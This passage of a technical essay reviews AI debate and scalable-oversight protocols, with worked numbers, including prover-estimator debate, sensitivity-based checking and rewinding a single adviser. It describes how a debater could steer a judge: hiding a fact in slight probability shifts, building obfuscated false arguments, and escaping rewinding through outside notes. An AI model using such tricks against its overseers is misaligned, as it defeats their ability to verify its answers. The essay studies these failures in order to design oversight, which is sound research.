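A researcher who carried out the whole plan with human raters would get the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, slightly better than the debate's 60%. So even with K = 1, the protocol as written is worth using only if the plan requires more than 20 million human judgements. For a review of 1,000 studies, a disputed debate would take about 20,000 times as much human work as asking for every judgement once. But the judge does this work only when Bob stops the debate, and an honest Bob rarely stops it if Alice follows the protocol.

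The constants also look unoptimized, since the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million answers, a sixth as many. Also reducing d from 150K to 10K would lower the number to about 15,000, but the honest debater's chances would then be only slightly better than even. That is still more answers than the caffeine review needs without a debate, but it shows that the 20 million figure results from how this proof was done and is not a minimum for debate.

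The published paper advises readers who are unsure about the constants to trust those in a second version of the proof, written in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes this version, which verifies the protocol's correctness but measures the participants' time only by their oracle queries. The Lean protocol also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so Lean did not check the joint draw. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

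The honest debater also has to predict human answers very accurately. In the proof, an honest Alice estimates each probability by simulating human answers, about 50 million per step if K = 1 and T = 1,000. She must be right to within about 1/1,200 at every step. If 75% of people would say "yes" and she predicts 74%, a dishonest Bob can stop the debate there and will almost certainly win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough. For the current protocol, I expect the required accuracy to be a more serious obstacle than computing time.

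### What can Alice do with the remaining margin?

An honest Bob tolerates small errors because his own estimates are imperfect. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that Alice can use this tolerance to send the judge information unrelated to the question. In their model, she knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. At each step she estimates the probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

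They show that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the chance that the judge rules for Alice stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its value under the plan itself. But the entries in the transcript are now slightly biased one way or the other, so somebody who knows what to look for can read the hidden fact from them. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until a substantial share of the fact has leaked.

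With K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so by this formula the leak takes on the order of six million steps to become substantial. (Holland and colleagues' discussion gives the rate as ΔT, which would mean only thousands of steps, but their theorem establishes the slower rate.) This is a minor practical threat to a review of 1,000 studies. Their more general point is harder to dismiss. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. Choosing among true arguments gives a debater much more freedom than shifting a probability by a fraction of a percentage point, but the theorem covers only such shifts in probability.

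As a remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting Bob object that Alice's last W statements are all skewed in the same direction. Under this rule, Alice wins at most one time in 150 if she shifts her figures by 1/(d√W) or more. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires a window of 256 steps, and the judge must sample human answers for every step in that window. With K = 1, their formula gives about 11 billion answers.

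### Letting the debater propose the plan

If the researcher has no plan and just asks whether caffeine improves learning, Alice has to devise a plan, justify each part, and carry out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the plan and its justification as a certificate. The debaters argue as before, but now about the procedure "check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan". The judge does the same amount of work up to constant factors, with or without noise.

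The theorems extend to NP with access to human judgement, or to the randomized counterpart of NP if the judgements are noisy, when the honest debater has a certificate, such as a good plan. The debater's time limit applies only once it has the certificate, so the theorems don't count the work of finding one, which may be the hardest part of the task.

With a certificate, the right answer becomes "yes" if at least one plan passes the checks and leads to "yes". Two defensible meta-analyses can reach opposite conclusions because they use different rules for including studies, and Alice could pick the one she likes. The checks would have to rule out such cherry-picking, but the theorem doesn't supply the checks.

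### When people are wrong in the same way

Asking more people reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If nine in ten raters would overlook a fatal flaw in a study, an honest Alice must put the probability of "flawed" at 10%, and asking millions more wouldn't change that. The debate is guaranteed to reach the answer that the plan would have reached with a human judgement at every step, including any mistakes in those judgements.

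The Lipschitz condition doesn't help either if people are completely wrong about even one query. It limits how much the outcome can change when every probability is slightly off. But one completely wrong answer makes the largest error 1, so the condition guarantees only that the outcome changes by less than K. If K is 1 or more, the answer can flip.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of queries, chosen either arbitrarily or at random. A certificate probably makes arbitrary errors more dangerous, because Alice can look for a plan whose justification depends on one of them. Without a certificate, the researcher's plan largely determines which questions come up.

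*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from the same team, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power in New York through a few words in laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice what those words did. The post suggests that an equally skilled opponent should have taken part in the drafting. That opponent could have pointed out the crucial phrase, but this would have helped only if the legislators could then understand its effect.

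### What people would have to be able to check

All these theorems require a transcript that people could check in full if they had enough time. The judge never reads most of it, but the honest debater must be able to produce it, and a person must be able to assess each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation of their results. An AI system that recognizes a flawed study from patterns it cannot put into words doesn't meet this requirement.

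One reply in the follow-up post is that such a transcript should always exist. This reply relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the system's reasoning should be translatable into human-sized steps without an exponential increase in length.

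A polynomial increase in steps can still be far too large. If the translation squares the number of steps, ten million become a hundred trillion. The post considers an AI system that answers quickly by using shortcuts learned from its training data. A human-checkable version of its reasoning might be about as long as the data itself, which is too long for any debater to write out.

One remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. Alice writes a short transcript in steps that the AI systems understand, Bob picks one, and Alice expands it into steps that people can judge. If the transcript has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of about a million. This works only if Bob knows which step of the transcript is wrong, and Alice may be able to construct an argument in which some step must be false although neither debater can tell which.

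## When can a false argument hide its error?

The OpenAI team that introduced cross-examination kept testing its rules in debates between people, and by 2020 it had found a problem that cross-examination does not solve. Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is a false argument that is easy to produce but contains an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

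### Physics debates between people

The debaters argued about physics puzzles involving, for example, icebergs, a circular train track or a ball on a string. The team hired judges through Positly, an online recruitment service, and at first got poor judgements, partly because the judges weren't paying attention. It then used a screening test to accept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already. Another person, who never saw the debate, answered questions about what the puzzle's wording meant.

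In each round, the debaters listed claims in support of their answers and could object to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater lost a little of their score for choosing the next claim, since a dishonest debater could otherwise stall forever by returning to the same question. Debaters could also state probabilities. The scoring rewarded accurate ones, because under a simple win-or-lose rule, a debater who put 99.99% on a claim that deserved 98% would still have won 98% of the time.

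These rules were meant to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. An obfuscated argument is neither. The method is easiest to see in formal logic, where "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

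- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first of these claims is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Bob knows that one of them must be wrong, but he can't say which because he doesn't know whether A is true. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

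In the physics debates, the statement also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano's method is to pick a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to derive from them.

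Cross-examination doesn't help here, because Alice can commit to every detail in advance. Her copies will agree with one another, and Bob still won't know which detail to attack.

Barnes and Christiano found that, as far as they could tell, a false argument with a well-hidden error existed for every physics question they had studied. They published several of these arguments as trees of claims and knew no easy way to locate the flaws other than checking every claim. One commenter noticed that in one debate, the honest side had given the claims the probabilities that someone would give them knowing only that the conclusion was false. The post is evidence that skilled people ran into the problem without looking for it, but it gives no win rates and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. When the commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had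 tested this systematically.

The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Two partly expanded honest trees contained 20 to 30 claims each, and an error in any one of many of them could have ruined the argument. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

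### Knowing that an error exists is not enough

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a feasible amount of time.

Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors up to there. She picks a number X somewhere in that range and claims that there is no factor below X and none from X upwards. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false. To say which, he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor is. (Barnes and Christiano split the whole range up to RSA-2048 itself. In that version Bob would always know a false half to attack, because one factor lies below the square root and the other above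 it.)

This is the same halving game used to settle the count of primes, but here Bob can't tell which half contains the factor. The square root of RSA-2048 is around 2¹⁰²⁴, so narrowing the range to a single candidate takes about 1,000 halvings. If Bob guesses each time, he has practically no chance of ending at the factor.

Bob can make his own case by proving that the fast test is reliable. But Alice can reply, as he did to her, that some step of the proof must be wrong although she can't tell which. If the judge checks one step from each argument, Bob's will be correct and Alice's almost certainly will be too.

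Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking a short proof, so Alice's failure to find an error in his proof is informative in a way that his failure to find a factor isn't. The physics debaters had no such clear contrast to point to. An expert may feel that one approach to a problem is clean and another will get messy, but a layperson can't check that feeling if it comes from having solved hundreds of problems.

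Limiting the debaters to polynomial time greatly reduces the range of problems debate can solve. With cross-examination and unlimited debaters, debate could solve problems in NEXP. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with polynomial-time debaters, the judge can trust answers only to problems in MA, a version of NP in which the judge may toss coins while checking the certificate. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands. If they can, Barnes and Christiano point out, a model trained to imitate a human checker could just read both arguments in full. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit on length, but a human has to check only one step.

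### Betting on the opponent's uncertainty

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes the need for Bob to find the error. He has to say only how likely each subclaim is, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
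3. She splits the claim into subclaims. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
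5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and she and Bob repeat steps 2 to 4 with his probability for it.

In the last round, the judge's verdict on the remaining claim replaces the random draw. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the comparison with human judgement in the last round counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

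Steps 2 to 4 test whether Bob is consistent. If he gives a claim a probability of 90% but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 40%, Alice gains half the stake on average by saying "too high".

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob has run the fast test and gives this a probability of 0%. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that each range is empty. Bob replies that exactly one claim is false and he can't tell which, so each is 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent with his original 0%, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She then picks a range and has to bet on whether his 90% is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 otherwise, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. To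 gain points on average, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

The guarantee is that Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does, if she is honest, can answer every subclaim, and uses decompositions that are stable enough. The number ρ measures how sensitive her decompositions are to error, and d is the number of times she splits a claim. The guarantee also covers dishonest strategies. For any such strategy, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice and lowers her average earnings roughly in proportion to how often she answers wrongly. Here Alice must commit to a strategy first and Bob may adapt to it, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

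"Somewhat more" includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol could still reward a wrong answer to a particular one.

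Both debaters must also have similar knowledge. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

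### Stability

A dishonest Bob can also give Bob's answer about the ten ranges. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that the theorem is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is therefore 99% likely to be right. His figures are consistent, and whichever step Alice chooses, she can show that he is off by only one percentage point. An honest Bob would give the same figures for an obfuscated proof of a false theorem. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

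Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the proof, ρ is 100, because the conclusion is always wrong if exactly one step fails each time, and this can happen when each step has only a 1% chance of failing.

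A small ρ prevents Bob from hiding a large error by dividing it into tiny errors across many subclaims. If he misstates the probability of a claim by some amount, he must either contradict himself or misstate the probability of at least one subclaim by 1/ρ of that amount. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who always picks his worst estimate can win back whatever she has lost.

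The first version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities (how likely each subclaim is, given the ones before it), and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 revision, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Alice may lose even when she is right if she can't find a stable decomposition, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from using an unstable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

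### Did this solve the problem?

In a comment on the announcement, Barnes admired the technical work but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The protocol doesn't handle the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her reading, the protocol still rules out honest arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

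Irving agreed and added that the experiments since 2018 had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, disagreed. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that the problem could be confined to honest arguments, and that the theorem should significantly change their views.

Pfau has a point about safety, because a liar could win the older recursive debates by obfuscating, and it was not obvious that a protocol could prevent this without making the debaters write everything out. But Barnes asked how many true answers debate can establish, and the theorem doesn't answer that, because nobody knows how many true answers have stable arguments.

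Barnes saw reasons for hope, because her recipe might not work for arbitrary propositions and her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. But she also gave a counterexample, a model that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated pairs. The model may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a person a compact argument for the translation.

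### Checking a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Everybody first agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers support it". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If the rule applied to her answers doesn't give the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
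2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than the agreed limit, ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule and on her answers, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After d rounds, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Step 2 measures sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. A "sensitive block" is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all subclaims under this rule.

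If a conclusion requires all n subclaims to be true, and Alice says they are, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, so the value is n.

Now suppose that the conclusion needs a majority and Alice says that two-thirds of the n subclaims are true. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of the n subclaims. Bob can give each subclaim she calls true a weight of 6/n, so that any n/6 of them together weigh 1. There are 2n/3 of these subclaims, so their total weight is 4, however large n is. In their revised paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this value equals the ρ in their stability condition.

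The value depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion, an error in any one of those 50 would overturn it, so the value rises to 50. If she can find the error in a 100-step proof, say at step 37, only a correction to that step could rescue the proof, so the value falls to 1 and her argument that the proof is wrong is perfectly stable.

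### The chance of catching a lie

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose Alice defends a false claim. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block and together weigh at least 1. All the subclaims together weigh at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that she answered wrongly, even without knowing which ones those are.

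The same reasoning applies to that subclaim in the next round, so after d rounds the chance that the judge is looking at a wrong answer is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ.

In Li and colleagues' running example, an AI system has done a social science project and has to defend a statistical assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose that each paper's correctness depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence depends on 99 observations that a person can check, so the full argument rests on 99³ = 970,299 observations. Suppose also that Alice claims a two-thirds majority at every level. The exact value for 66 out of 99 is 66/17, or about 3.9, so a limit of 4 allows her argument.

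If Alice is lying, one run of the debate catches her with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. An honest Alice always wins, so a single loss proves that she is lying. Over 190 runs, a liar has about a 95% chance of losing at least once. The table compares this with less stable arguments of the same size.

| What the conclusion needs at each level | Value | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for 95% confidence |
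|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 claimed true | about 4 | 1/64 | 190 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed true | 50 | 1/125,000 | 374,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1/970,299 | 2.9 million |

In the last row, checking every observation once would take less work than running the debates.

The whole-transcript protocol of doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 observations. The new protocol needs 190 human judgements over 190 runs, but Alice answers only 297 subclaims per run, or about 56,000 in total.

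This calculation treats the judge's verdicts as correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly rejected 1% of true observations, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. A single loss would then prove nothing, and the rules would have to depend on how Alice's loss rate compares with an honest debater's.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, their guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Second, honesty is a dominant strategy, one that is best for a debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice. They expect this to make training more stable, though that remains a prediction.

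Alice must still know the answers to her subclaims under this protocol. Bob's calculation may also be slow, because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims for an arbitrary rule. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, since all the subclaims that Alice calls true get the same weight.

### Could a better protocol do more?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree of claims, can talk to her without limit, and can ask questions about what a person would judge. If the value is at least ρ at every step, the checker must ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ of these questions to be right with 95% probability. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 questions, against the protocol's 190. If all 99 subclaims are needed at each level,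 the minimum is about 873,000.

However the checker spreads its questions over the tree, there is some set of end points that it will probably miss and that would reverse the conclusion if wrong. A checker that misses them sees the same argument from Alice whether they are right or wrong.

This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate using a single judgement, because m also counts the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, and in that protocol he has to predict all of them.

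Like the earlier theorems, the proof treats human judgement as a black box that only answers queries. It also assumes that the claims at the ends of the tree are all different. Real debaters may do better. A mathematician can often see that a lemma is suspicious without checking its proof, because she knows how it relates to other things that are true. Barnes also hopes for a protocol that could detect when the debaters have this kind of understanding and would have found any flaw. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, but such a protocol would have to use more than answers to separate queries. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could fully open the black box, since that would mean "reading the code" of human judgement.

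### Which arguments can bounded debaters settle?

The length of an argument matters as much as its stability. In the halving game, both halves have to be right, so the value at each split is only 2. But a computation of a million steps takes 20 halvings, and 2²⁰ is about a million. If Bob can't tell which half is false, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending at the faulty step, no better than picking a step at random. A lie can also be hard to catch in majorities that are nested deeply enough. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the guaranteed chance of catching it in one run is also about one in a million.

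| Argument | Can debaters with limited computing power settle it? |
|---|---|
| Short enough for the debaters to write out in full | Yes, even if every step is necessary, by doubly-efficient debate |
| Too long to write out, but with few levels and plenty of spare evidence at each | Yes, by prover-estimator debate or random checking, if the honest debater can answer the subclaims |
| Too long to write out, with every step necessary, but the debaters can recognise a false part when they see it | Yes, by the original recursive debate, but only if the rules stop Alice from switching to parts that Bob cannot assess |
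| Too long to write out, with every step necessary, and the debaters cannot tell which part is false | No. The newer protocols reject such arguments whether they are true or false |

Many arguments will span more than one row. A two-thirds majority of papers is stable evidence, but each paper may depend on 50 steps that all have to be right. Alice would pass the sensitivity check on the literature as a whole but fail it when Bob asked about a particular paper. To pass both times, she would also need overlapping evidence for that paper, such as replications or a second analysis of the same data.

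Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the two kinds of claim separately. Debaters would have to support mathematical subclaims with Lean proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide this way. The judge would also need to know that the evidence overlaps in the right way. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately judge whether the pieces are independent, and leave that question to experiments.

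## When is a second debater needed?

One adviser is enough when the answer to an NP question is "yes", because the adviser can show the judge a certificate, such as a completed sudoku grid, which the judge can check without trusting the adviser. Even in consultancy, an adviser told to defend a false "yes" would have no certificate to show, and a careful judge would notice.

A "no" answer is harder to check. An adviser assigned to argue that a solvable puzzle has no solution can report that a long search found nothing, and an honest adviser with an unsolvable puzzle might write the same report. If the puzzle has a solution, a second debater can settle the matter by producing the completed grid. If an able opponent would win by producing one and doesn't, the judge has good reason to think that no solution exists.

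Some questions have a certificate whether the answer is yes or no. An example is whether a given 600-digit number has a prime factor below 10¹⁰⁰. The number's complete factorization settles the question, because the judge can multiply the factors together, test that each is prime, and look at the smallest. For such questions one adviser is enough, whichever side it takes, because the judge can reject any answer that comes without a certificate.

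The judge also needs the resources to check what a lone adviser provides. The adviser could supply the kind of certificate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, a plan with its justification, but checking it might require thousands of human judgements.

### Can random questions replace the opponent?

A polynomial-time judge who asks random questions can shorten long checks and settle every problem in PSPACE with only one adviser, or "prover", even a dishonest one. Complexity theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". Since two debaters also reach PSPACE, the second one seems unnecessary.

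A small example shows how the proof works. Three of the four ways to make x and y true or false make "x or y" true, but Alice claims that all four do. In a debate, she has to split her count between the cases where x is false and those where x is true. The correct counts are 1 and 2. She says 1 and 3, and Bob points to the 3. Without Bob, the judge could pick one of the two counts to check at random, but would miss the lie half the time, and almost always in a game with many rounds.

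The proof replaces logic with arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x or y" has the same value as x + y − xy. Adding up this expression for y = 0 and y = 1 gives x + 1, which is 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, the correct counts. Alice now has to state this formula instead of the counts. To get a total of 4, she might claim that it is 2x + 1. The judge picks a random number, say x = 7, for which her formula gives 15. The original expression gives 7 when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, a total of 8, so she is lying. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks from a thousand numbers, at most one of them lets the lie through.

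For longer formulas, the judge and Alice repeat this for each variable, and the random numbers replace Bob. But the judge could work out "7 or 1", which has no meaning in logic, only because "or" has a known formula. Suppose the judge instead had to work out whether an expert would call a study flawed. The judge can ask an expert about any actual study, whose text a computer stores as zeros and ones, but not about a study whose first bit is 7.

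A cleverer proof would not get around this in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations may consult an arbitrary black box. The PCP theorem, a related result that lets the judge test a suitably rewritten certificate by reading three of its bits at random, is also false in that setting.

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The debate theorem relativizes because the judge's quick check at the end can include an ordinary query to the oracle, and the proof doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the oracle works.

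*How to Avoid Debate* cites a rule from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The rule is sensible when a human makes the final check, but too strict for tasks that a program can check, such as running known code on given data. In those tasks the judge has the formulas, and single-prover methods are already widely used in practice, notably in blockchains.

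### When one wrong answer changes the result

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. Checking a clause takes one human judgement, and exactly one clause is bad. Alice says the contract is fine. If the judge checks ten clauses at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1%, and a 95% chance requires 950 checks. If a second debater, Bob, has read the contract and wants to win, he will point out the bad clause, and the judge needs to check only that one.

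Alice can't help the judge much here, even if she is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* relies on a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, and no answer gives information about the others, the judge has to check them all. The proof concerns black boxes without patterns among their answers, but real clauses are less independent, since a reader who finds one careless clause will suspect its neighbours.

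The same paper shows that one adviser is enough if the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If Alice's result is wrong, then more than that fraction of the answers behind it must be wrong too, and random checks will probably hit one. The simplest protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice carries out the plan and lists every question it puts to the oracle, with her predicted answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would no longer match if she changed an entry.
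2. She proves that the plan gives her result when it uses the answers on the list. The answers are now just data, so this is an ordinary computation and the existing single-prover methods apply.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge compares her answers with real ones.

A false result survives these checks at most about one time in seven, and repetition lowers that further. The number of checks depends on ε but not on the length of the plan. For a plan with a million human judgements, the judge would need roughly the following:

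| Wrong answers needed to change the result | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| A single answer | 950,000 |

An opponent who knows where a wrong answer is reduces the number to one in every row.

The fingerprint protects the judge only if the adviser lacks the computing power to forge it. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives a version that is secure against an adviser with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the judge. If the questions at each stage of the plan depend on earlier answers, the number of checks in that version also grows with the number of stages.

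The paper leaves open which realistic tasks are robust. It argues that a result that depends on a few human answers doesn't mean much anyway, because people make mistakes, and suggests adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority. That helps against random slips, but it doesn't make the contract robust. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, three wrong answers out of 5,000 are still enough to change the result if they concern the same clause. However many people the judge asks, errors in about one answer in 2,000 are enough, so the protocol would need about 4,000 checks. Redundancy has to come from the argument itself, as when several independent studies support the same conclusion.

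A single prover can also be enough for fragile computations if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The judge can then query it at numbers other than 0 and 1, as with "or", and needs only one query. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every database entry, so someone trustworthy would have to calculate it.

### Rewinding the adviser

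A judge who controls the computer on which an AI adviser runs can save the adviser's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to do without the fingerprint. Alice works out the full record of the computation, encodes it so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps it to herself. The judge saves her state at that point and restores it before every request for an entry. Alice never remembers the previous questions, so her answers can't depend on them, and she is as committed as if she had written out the whole record. Cross-examination uses copies of a debater in the same way, but there the opponent chooses the questions.

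Rewinding one prover is as powerful as questioning two provers who can't communicate. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding works for robust computations even against a prover with unlimited computing power, with a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. The judge has to process the description of the computation once, but can reuse that work for every later input.

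The proof uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage, partly because AI systems may undermine cryptography. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. But the guarantee fails if Alice can keep notes anywhere that the judge doesn't rewind, and an AI agent with access to files or the internet would have many such places.

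They tested what resources the protocol needs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Following the 2018 debate experiment, they trained a small classifier to guess a digit from six of its nonzero pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation used this classifier as the oracle, ran it on many random views of one image, and accepted a proposed digit if the classifier guessed that digit for more than half of the views.

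The number of views, and so of oracle gates in the circuit, ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The judge's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. At the largest size, the direct computation needed 840,000 times as many. According to the proof, the judge's chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. The judge became faster than the direct computation at about seven million views, and took an eighth as long at the largest size. The adviser took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

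The formula explains why the number of queries stayed steady. About 31% of the answers would have had to change to reverse a typical majority, and at that level 77 random checks give the required certainty for a circuit of any size. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the classifier's majority was correct and fairly robust. They acknowledge that a judge could have estimated these majorities without an adviser by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than take a majority of the answers, for example when it uses earlier answers to choose its next questions. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with a reasonable number of queries, but it isn't evidence that one adviser can replace debate on a realistic task.

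### Who supplies the honest debater?

Both papers aim to remove debate's assumption that there is a truthful debater, which *How to Avoid Debate* calls "particularly concerning". Guan and colleagues add that oversight is most important when we don't know whether we can trust any AI system.

Debate's advocates expect the self-play training that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe to produce an honest system, rather than expecting to find one ready-made. Their reason is that Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies whether or not he cares about the truth. Self-play should also keep Alice and Bob about equally capable.

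That is a reason to hope for an honest debater, but debate's advocates think more is necessary. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists requirements that do not follow from the zero-sum rule: guarantees about exploration (that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones), a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

Single-prover proofs also need an honest adviser to be useful, since a dishonest one can always refuse to prove anything. But the worst likely outcome with a dishonest adviser is that the judge learns nothing, whereas with two dishonest debaters the judge may accept a false answer. This is a good reason to prefer a single adviser for tasks that are robust enough, even if the judge has to make more checks.

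### What the opponent has to know

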